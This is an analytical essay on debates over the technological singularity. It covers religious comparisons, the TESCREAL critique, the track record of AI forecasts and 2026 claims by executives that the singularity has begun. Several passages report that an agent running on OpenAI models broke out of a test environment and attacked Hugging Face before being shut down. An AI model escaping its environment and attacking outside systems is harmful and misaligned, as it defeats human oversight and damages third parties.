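A belief can resemble religion and be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The resemblance was real, but it had no bearing on the physical evidence. Most astronomers accepted a version of Lemaître's idea after 1965, when the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radiation that turned out to be left over from the early universe.

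The likeness to religion matters more when somebody asks us to take a believer's word. Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true. A disinterested expert would endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false, so her endorsement multiplies the odds by four and raises the probability to 31 per cent. Someone who badly wants it to be true would endorse it 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 85 per cent if it were false, so his endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.12 and raises the probability to 11 per cent. A thousand people who share his hope for the same reason add little more, because their endorsements are not independent.

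These figures are invented, but they show that the religious comparison can make applause at a Singularity Summit weaker evidence without weakening an argument whose premises anyone can check. Such an argument is equally good whoever presents it. Similarly, the suspicion that Kurzweil's dates are convenient for people who are afraid of dying is a reason to check his calculations before accepting them.

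The same test applies to other motives. The head of an AI company may make money from a belief in imminent superintelligence, and an academic may take comfort in believing that her expertise will stay rare. Hofstadter's testimony deserves somewhat more weight than most because he hated his conclusion, though fear can distort judgement too.

Singularitarians have answered the comparison with religion in several ways. Kurzweil said he came to his views by studying technology trends to time his inventions, not by looking for a substitute for religion. Yudkowsky wrote rules to keep religious motives out of the engineering. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine connected with effective altruism, accepts part of the comparison but denies that there is any harm in it. Brennan is "all for religion" if that means looking for purpose in improving this world, which Brennan notes atheists have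 done since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

Brennan's reply answers the complaint that singularitarians have hopes, but not Bringsjord's complaint that they lack sufficient reasons for them. To answer Bringsjord, singularitarians would have to show that their reasons are sufficient.

### The charge that critics would not argue

By 2016 Amnon Eden had spent several years trying to get advocates and critics to answer each other, and he thought many critics were avoiding the argument. He wrote that scientific controversies are common, but that the critics in this one were trying to show there was nothing legitimate to discuss. Some used "Rapture of the Nerds" to dismiss any concern about AI as a cult's worship of technology. An American think-tank instead accused Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking of hating technology, calling them "fear-mongering luddites".

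Eden's best example of a missed argument is the warning that machines could harm people out of indifference. Critics who attack the plot of *The Terminator* think they have refuted this warning by explaining that machines have no reason to hate people. Eden illustrates the indifference with how people treat animals. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to. To refute the warning, a critic has to show that a far more capable system would care about people or lack the power to harm them. Eden adds that some journalists attributed film plots to authors who had explicitly rejected them.

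His complaint fits the press and lobbyists better than scholars. Nordmann, Modis, and Allen and Greaves had all argued at length by then, and so had the critics Eden recruited for his own book. But by Chalmers's count, some scholars in his symposium had also hardly engaged with the argument.

Eden also overstated the agreement among experts. He compared the controversy to those over climate change and genetic engineering, where experts agree more than the public thinks, and said that AI experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive. In AI Impacts' survey that year, experts' estimates differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. Eden calls for a reasoned debate in his report but ends it by warning against leaving the subject to "opinionated philistines".

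### The Singularity Shadow

David Wood, who had come home enthusiastic from the 2008 summit, later blamed part of the hostility on his own side. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he calls the advocates' bad habits the "Singularity Shadow" and names seven: certainty about the date, certainty about the outcome, hype, complacency about risk, giving the term too many meanings, opposition to regulation on principle, and preoccupation with the subject.

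Wood argues that critics make an error of reasoning when they dismiss the whole idea because of these habits. He is right that an idea can be correct even if its advocates are bad. But some of the seven habits are part of the claims themselves. Without his certainty about dates, Kurzweil's forecast would be much vaguer, so a critic who attacks that certainty is attacking the substance of his view.

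Wood then looks for psychological reasons why critics resist. He draws on *The Denial of Death*, in which Ernest Becker argued that people build religions, philosophies and art partly to numb the fear of dying. Wood thinks people fear the extinction or demotion of humanity in the same way. He suggests that critics who feel this fear welcome any argument that AI is overhyped, or that somebody could always unplug it. Some may also hope that the mind is a soul that can survive the body, which would make them hostile to the idea of a machine that matches the mind.

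Geraci says singularitarians want machines to save them from death, and Wood turns the religious comparison round by saying that sceptics deny the singularity because they fear death. Both explanations may be true of some people, but Wood gives no evidence of how many critics his fits, and it doesn't fit the best-known ones. Allen and Walsh both expected machines to match people eventually, which someone trying to protect the uniqueness of the human soul would be unlikely to believe.

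Wood's remedy also sounds rather religious. He thinks careful arguments will not be enough, and that advocates should also offer a "credible, engaging, positive vision" in which AI lifts human minds to higher levels of transcendence. He sees the danger in this and warns that an argument should not win by emotional appeal.

### Who gets to decide?

Several critics care less about whether the forecast is true than about how believing it affects politics. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, argued in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that people create technology by designing it, paying for it and supplying the data it needs. If they describe it as a process that runs on its own, they stop asking who is responsible for it and who ought to be paid. He thought that a society that gives so little importance to human agency will in practice deny people influence and dignity.

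In the transhumanist discussion *The Singularity: Fact or Fiction or Somewhere In-between?* (2016), Gareth John lists Lanier among Kurzweil's critics. John admires Kurzweil but has a related worry that Kurzweil underestimates the part people play, since they bring their own prejudices and conflicting aims to building these machines.

Lanier's point holds for AI research in 2026, because people at the companies still choose its direction and how much to spend. But people can make every decision without anyone controlling the result. In a race, each firm may choose to go faster even though all of them would prefer to go slower. Lanier gives good reasons to distrust the word "inevitable" and to hold companies responsible for what they build, but he does not show that a feedback loop would fail if people decided to build one.

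In *Singing the Singularity*, written before the New York summit, the self-described transhumanist Mike Treder (2009) complained more specifically about singularitarians who considered the singularity desirable and said that they alone knew how to make it "friendly". He thought that some intelligence-driven break in history was likely before the end of the century and that people should study it, and that mocking the idea drew attention away from useful speculation.

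Treder called this attitude technocracy, rule by experts. Its appeal is the idea that a few very clever people could solve the world's problems if voters and regulators did not slow them down. He was surprised that anyone still believed this after the damage that the self-appointed "best and brightest" had done. He saw parallels with Christian millenarians, who expect a coming kingdom to put everything right, and he feared that people who expected superintelligence to end poverty, disease and climate change soon would likewise see little reason to work on them now.

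The readers who replied were divided. One said he knew no supporter of the Singularity Institute who assumed the outcome would be good, and that Treder had taken his definition from something Yudkowsky wrote nearly ten years earlier and no longer believed. He also thought Treder contradicted himself by accusing people both of assuming the singularity would be good and of arrogantly trying to make it good. Another answered that vastly more people had learned about the singularity from Kurzweil's books than from the institute, and that most of these fans simply wanted it to arrive and dismissed any public policy on AI risks. He wrote that ignoring them because a small group held subtler views was like a Rosicrucian complaining that Richard Dawkins had overlooked his sect when criticising Christianity.

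Both readers were probably right about the people they had in mind. Treder's first accusation fits enthusiasts for Kurzweil's future. His charge of technocracy fits the institute in its early years, when it planned to build the decisive machine on its own, but it fits Yudkowsky less well now that he wants governments to halt the work.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru made the political criticism much broader in 2023 with the acronym TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres used to be a longtermist. Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that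 Gebru founded, summarises its thesis. Torres and Gebru make several claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. The seven movements overlap in people and ideas.
2. Their values motivate much of the effort to build AGI.
3. Those values come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.
4. Racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among the people building AGI, so their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.
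5. Talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people to avoid accountability.

The history of the singularitarians gives the first claim good support. They came out of the Extropian movement and later recruited through the rationalist community. Brennan, the thesis's most detailed critic, accepts that the acronym can help outsiders here. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will determine much of the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who a medieval peasant would think agree about nearly everything.

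Brennan objects that Torres turns shared assumptions into a single creed and treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia, which published a digest of the paper, notes that not everyone connected with these movements holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to the movements. If the thesis requires no more than this, Brennan's objection applies more to some of Torres's other writing than to the paper.

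The second claim is harder to establish because AI researchers had other motives. In the 1950s, decades before the first Extropian journal, they already wanted to build machines as intelligent as people, and companies now expect to make a lot of money from AI. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and complained that it leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which does not address the omission.

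The third and fourth claims concern descent. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's account of two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control which people had children, in some countries by forced sterilisation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second, which relies on genetic technology and the choices of individual parents. Vesoulis (2026), in *Unnatural Selection*, provides some recent evidence of a connection, reporting that some technologists and investors have responded to the risks of AI by funding companies that select or improve human embryos, mainly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence.

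This shows that a few people connect the two subjects today, but not that the people building AGI generally share the eugenicists' prejudices. Critics of embryo selection also still have to explain how far a voluntary choice by parents resembles forced sterilisation. An idea's origins don't make it false, any more than its likeness to religion does. The value of *r* doesn't depend on whether singularitarians are descended from eugenicists. The harm that present systems do to particular groups matters, but researchers can measure it directly without settling who influenced whom in the 1920s.

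Torres also argues that these movements are dangerous because they could justify sacrificing living people for trillions of future ones. Brennan replies that their members mostly treat such conclusions as puzzles to solve, and that in practice they do what every movement does, such as raising funds and talking to governments. More importantly, Brennan thinks the disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes that AI may kill everybody within 30 years has an ordinary reason to work on that risk and needs no theory about the distant future, whereas a skeptic will worry more about climate change.

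Brennan is right about AI risk within the lifetimes of people alive today. The philosophy matters more when the risk is very small or far away, because only someone who gives great weight to future generations would put that risk ahead of present suffering.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart make a calmer version of the political criticism that doesn't rely on an account of eugenics. They sort the existing definitions of AGI and argue that these contain incompatible values and assumptions. A definition based on economically valuable work, for example, measures intelligence by paid jobs and leaves out raising a child at home. Someone can accept this criticism and still expect AI to speed up its own development.

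### Scorn and good arguments

A few examples suggest that tone is a poor guide to how well a writer on the singularity argues, though nobody seems to have measured this. Readers who cannot follow the technical dispute may still be tempted to trust the more courteous side.

In *Superlatvity Exposed* (2009), a blogger attacks "that atrocity exhibition Yudkowsky" and tells a supporter of Kurzweil that hardly anyone outside a small circle of futurists takes his authorities seriously. The blogger also argues, sensibly, that although science benefits from outliers, a popular bestseller has not passed the tests that a scientific consensus has, and that the supporter could check this in a citation index. That was reasonable advice for a non-specialist in 2009, but it leads to a different result now that Hinton, Bengio and other leading researchers have written that an intelligence explosion is possible.

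Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is much more polite in *The Singularity Is Far*. He explains that his field has taught him to put aside grand questions, such as how to build human-level AI, when there are "vastly easier prerequisite questions that we already don't know how to answer". This is good advice for doing research, but a less reliable way to predict when others will succeed. Engineers built language models without first answering many of the questions about thought and meaning that had looked like prerequisites.

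Steven Pinker wrote in 2008, in a passage quoted by John, that there was "not the slightest reason to believe" in a coming singularity, and that "sheer processing is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". The first remark is an exaggeration, since Good had given a reason more than forty years earlier, even if it was not sufficient. The second is a fair objection to forecasts based on hardware alone. Pinker made much better objections in 2026.

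Advocates, by contrast, are prone to grandeur. Broderick (2012), a contributor to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, describes a future with "no knowable Chernobyl or Fukushima Daiichi to deplore in advance", only "opacity". Yet he has just described technological time as a series of S-curves, each replacing the last as it flattens. If that pattern continues, the future is not entirely opaque. His rhetoric hides the conflict between extrapolating a curve and calling the future unknowable. Chalmers's plain, numbered premises may not be true, but that format makes a false premise easier to find and would have exposed this conflict.

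Ridicule has practical effects even when it contains no argument. Chalmers and MIRI both had reason to think that the subject's reputation kept some researchers away, so the silence of respectable scientists before about 2010 is weaker evidence against the idea. Some of them had surely considered it and found it poor, but others may have stayed silent for fear of their colleagues' ridicule, and nobody can now tell how many were in each group.

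## When was the singularity predicted, and has it begun?

Some predicted dates have passed, and critics who mock singularitarians often bring up the missed ones. But the best-known forecasts do not all concern the same event, and several are for dates that are still years away.

| Forecaster | What he expected | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | End of the century | Failed |
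| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers with human-level intelligence | 2010 | The computing power arrived, the intelligence did not |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040 and 2050 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, not before 2005 | 2030 | Open |
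| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | The singularity, with people merging with machines | 2045 | Open, and partly too vague to score |

Good's failed prediction still counts against him, although he gave only a probability, and an event with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen 40 per cent of the time. He had allowed 35 years, and AI in 2000 was nowhere near what he described.

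Moravec's failed prediction is more instructive. In 1988 he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. Supercomputers passed that figure well before his deadline, and by 2008 the fastest ran at a hundred times that speed. His hardware forecast was right, but nobody had the software needed to match the brain.

In the same essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The first prediction is hard to judge. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2029 by enlarging the kind of model it already had in 2023, the means arguably existed on time.

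In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, his predicted date for human-level AI. In this test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from the people. But Kurzweil could win the bet and still be wrong about human-level AI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, interviewed in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence".

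Kurzweil predicted that 2045 would bring a "profound and disruptive transformation", but anyone could claim or deny that this had happened. He also predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He measured power in calculations per second, so chips might reach his figure without transforming anything, much as they reached Moravec's.

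### Always about twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute published *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Moravec's first forecast (22 years ahead) and Kurzweil's forecast for human-level AI (24 years ahead) are both within that range.

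Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predicted dates followed much the same pattern as non-experts', and that current predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. They thought this was unsurprising, because people become good at predicting when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback.

They also tested whether forecasters choose a date just in time to save their own lives, as *IEEE Spectrum*'s editors had hinted Kurzweil did, and found no such tendency in the data.

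The database has a bias towards early dates that is hard to remove, because someone who expects AI in 200 years has less reason to publish a date than someone who expects it in 20. But a poor record of prediction is not evidence that AI is far away. If the dates carry no information, they can be too late as well as too early. For example, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected progress in mathematics to come later than it did.

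### Marking Kurzweil's homework

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than anyone else in the movement, and people still disagree about how many came true. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 himself and counted 127 of them (86 per cent) as entirely or essentially correct. He counted predictions that came true a year or two late as essentially correct.

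Armstrong would not rely on Kurzweil's own assessment, so he recruited volunteers through LessWrong to grade the predictions in the same chapter. They judged roughly four in ten true or weakly true. When he repeated the exercise with the 2019 predictions, the figure fell to about a quarter.

Much of the gap comes from how the predictions were worded. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. A phone in a pocket might satisfy a generous marker but not a strict one. He also predicted that people would produce most text by dictating it to a computer. That was plainly wrong for 2009, but dictation has since improved enough that he could call the prediction early.

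Neither score accounts for how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can score 86 per cent with easy predictions, such as that computers will get smaller, so a fair test would compare Kurzweil's predictions with ordinary guesses made in 1999 about the same things. Nobody has a list of such guesses. The fall in accuracy from his predictions for 2009 to those for 2019 is more informative than either percentage, because he made both sets in the same book. It suggests that he expected change to come faster than it did, which matters because his main claim is that change accelerates.

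### The announcements

Since 2025 the question has changed from when the singularity will come to whether it is already here. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." That June he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started.

The rest of the essay is much more cautious. Altman describes the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but says this isn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. He also mentions other loops, in which money from AI pays for more data centres and robots may one day build the factories that make robots. He expects people to get used to each new wonder, and to still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

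Altman made the blunter claim on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026: "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, notes that days earlier an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X that same week, in response to a post about the attack and other advances. He had been saying so since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and he repeated it a few days later, arguing that AI was "already superhuman at many things".

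According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May 2026, after Google's annual developer conference, that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He regarded the AI agents of the time as a dress rehearsal.

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe with his brother John, gave the most precise date. The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) reports that he opened a conference on 29 April 2026 by calling that day "day 119 of the singularity", which makes 1 January the first day. The brothers repeated the date in an August letter to investors, which Primack and Lawler first reported in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026).

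The Collisons used "singularity" to mean an economic turning point. Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* summarises the letter, in which they and a colleague admit that the word is vague and possibly overused. They had noticed a break in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people start firms, and had run the business for eight months on the assumption that the turning point had come. Stripe's revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of the year.

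On 17 October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that there was now convincing evidence the singularity had begun. His lecture, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), is the fullest case for that claim. By the singularity he means a time when AI drastically increases the pace of science and technology, so that people find it hard to keep up.

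Clark's evidence comes from several fields. Besides the surge in Anthropic's output of code, he points to AI systems that have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, in many cases supplying the central idea. Biologists have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and drugs largely designed by AI are in trials. AI systems can also increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, which might ease the shortage of experiments that sceptics expect to slow progress.

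*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) cites six days in November as evidence. In those six days, an Anthropic mathematician released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two AI companies posted, five hours apart, rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation.

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had once spoken at a Singularity Summit, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by the singularity. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and argued that none had been met. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, which is Kurzweil's version. Technology is not beyond human control, because we could still switch it off. AI cannot outdo the best people at everything. Marcus had drawn up ten tasks for a bet with the AI policy researcher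 Miles Brundage, including an Oscar-quality screenplay and a Nobel-quality discovery, and by his count AI could do at most two.

He also cites companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. That is evidence against exaggerated claims about jobs, but no standard definition of the singularity mentions employment. His complaint about definitions was fair when he wrote in July, but it doesn't apply to Clark, who gave a definition in October. Marcus doubts that our descendants will pick out a single moment as the singularity, and he considers Hassabis's "foothills" the safer claim.

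Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney deny that today's systems can improve themselves at all. They argue in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends. The model that broke into Hugging Face was exactly the same afterwards. To get a better model, people have to start another training run with new data and thousands of chips.

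All this is true, but Good's machine only has to design a better machine, not change itself, and a model with fixed parameters can help design its successor. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they say that people still start and direct every round. They also argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which machines could overtake us. A feedback loop needs only one ability, that of doing AI research, but the objection does count against the claim that AI has surpassed people in general.

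Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the Hugging Face attack showed incompetence in network security and had nothing to do with superintelligence. He accepted that AI was slowly taking over the work of improving AI, but thought that using tools to make better tools was as old as flint. Programmers have used compilers to build better compilers for decades. The comparison shows that this kind of feedback loop isn't new, but it doesn't show that the loop is still as weak as it was, because compilers never produced ideas for better compilers.

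Crowcroft also said that Musk and the AI companies were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Clark do have an interest, since they all help to run companies that sell AI, and Clark openly calls himself a participant as well as a narrator. Stripe sent its letter while confirming that it was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models, reportedly for more than $7 billion.

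But executives' financial interests do not reliably predict what they will say. Jensen Huang was then chief executive of Nvidia, which sold the chips that the AI boom depended on. He had told a podcast in March 2026 that human-level AI had effectively arrived, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Mathematicians with no financial stake in Anthropic can also check whether a proof is correct.

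Some replies came from people who take the singularity seriously. Shivam collects several that *Business Insider* obtained. Roman Yampolskiy, who had argued against Walsh that a singularity may be near, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own claim, because Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. James Barrat, who has written books warning about AI, agreed with Altman and thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI was already out of control.

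Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who drifts across the event horizon can never return, but at that moment everything looks the same as before. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems, though brilliant, cannot keep learning on the job.

If Bostrom is right, we cannot use everyday observation to refute the claim that the singularity has arrived, as Marcus partly does, or use the feeling that events have become dizzying to support it. Seth makes much the same point as Modis did about the missing knee: an exponential curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. Altman uses almost the same image in his essay as a reason for calm. But if progress is "one smooth curve", as he puts it, the singularity has no starting point on it, and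 he had no reason to announce it in July 2026 rather than in 2016.

### Acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence

Eden's definition requires all three, so each of them can be checked against the claim.

**Acceleration** is the easiest claim to support, if it is limited to AI. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Companies also release models more often. Shivam cites figures from *Forbes* in which the time between releases of Anthropic's leading models fell from 444 days to 186, then 73, and then an average of about 60 during 2026. He warns that version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

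Clark and the Collisons claim more than this with less evidence. Clark says that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. His examples show that AI can do some scientific work, but he doesn't compare the rate of discovery before and after AI. He accepts that research productivity has been falling for half a century, and to show that AI has reversed this trend he would need the same kind of measurement that revealed it. Stripe's revenue is even weaker evidence about the world economy. The share of it that comes from AI and cryptocurrency companies more than doubled in a year, and a firm that serves a booming industry will grow quickly whether or not the wider economy does.

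**Discontinuity** is missing, and Altman practically denies it in his essay by saying he expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit". He also forecast systems with novel insights for 2026 and useful robots for perhaps 2027, but nobody past Vinge's event horizon should be able to make such forecasts. Noah Smith wrote in an earlier Noahpinion post that AI at or above the human level was "certainly here", but that "the world remains much the same".

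Loss of control would also be a discontinuity, and Marcus's reply treats it a little too hastily. OpenAI was able to shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so people still control individual systems, but it is less clear that they control the pace of the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that no company was willing to stop on its own. This is a serious problem, but arms races had it before computers existed.

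**Superintelligence** has not arrived. Musk is right that AI is superhuman at many things, but pocket calculators were already superhuman at arithmetic. AI may now be far beyond the best people in parts of mathematics, but a superintelligence would have to be far beyond them in nearly every field.

So on the three-part definition the singularity has not happened. The speakers could answer that they said only that it had begun, since Clark writes of "early stages" and Hassabis speaks of "foothills". That claim is harder to refute, but it can't be confirmed yet, because these are early stages only if the later ones follow. If AI progress levels off in 2028, people will remember 2026 as a boom rather than the start of the singularity.

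The answer changes again with other senses of the word:

| What "the singularity has begun" might mean | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of the work of improving AI | True |
| The economy has reached a turning point | Testable, but only with several more years of data |
| A quantity is heading to infinity on a definite date | Nobody has shown it, and none of the speakers claims it |
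| The future has become impossible to predict | False for the speakers, who keep predicting it |
| Machines surpass people at everything | False |
| People are merging with machines | False |
| We have crossed a point of no return without noticing | Untestable until someone says what we can no longer undo |

The companies can defend the first sense best, and it is also the weakest. Hardly any sceptic of 2026 denies it, and Crowcroft does not.

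### Transformation without an explosion

In a Noahpinion post of 20 November 2026, Smith says both sides may be arguing about the wrong thing, because steady progress could transform or endanger the world as thoroughly as an intelligence explosion. He points out that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an explosion. If AI continues at this pace, he expects it to outdo people in most fields within a fairly small number of years and to look like a god to us, whether or not there was an explosion.

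Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would mean smooth change in the economy. Businesses tend to adopt a technology once it is good enough to pay for itself. Productivity there then rises quickly for a while before levelling off, as it did when factories installed electric power. Smith calls these episodes "little local Singularities". A steadily improving AI could set off one after another, in accounting one year and in laboratories the next. People in each trade would experience a sudden change that would not appear on a chart of AI capability.

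His argument about policy is more debatable. He reasons that if an explosion is possible, AI will reach the threshold for it sooner or later. Halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, which he considers "small potatoes". Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. An explosion would immediately outpace research on AI safety, though that research might keep up if progress were steady and somewhat slower.

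A delay of two to five years is significant when progress from bad arithmetic to advanced mathematics took three. Smith also assumes that nothing learned in the extra time would help, which advocates of slowing down dispute. By his own account, a slowdown would be useful in one kind of future and nearly useless in the other, so it matters a good deal which we are in. He can reply that if nothing can be done about an explosion, governments should plan for the steady case anyway. But that reply depends on his judgement that a halt is impossible, and he concedes that people might manage at least a slowdown if they became frightened enough.
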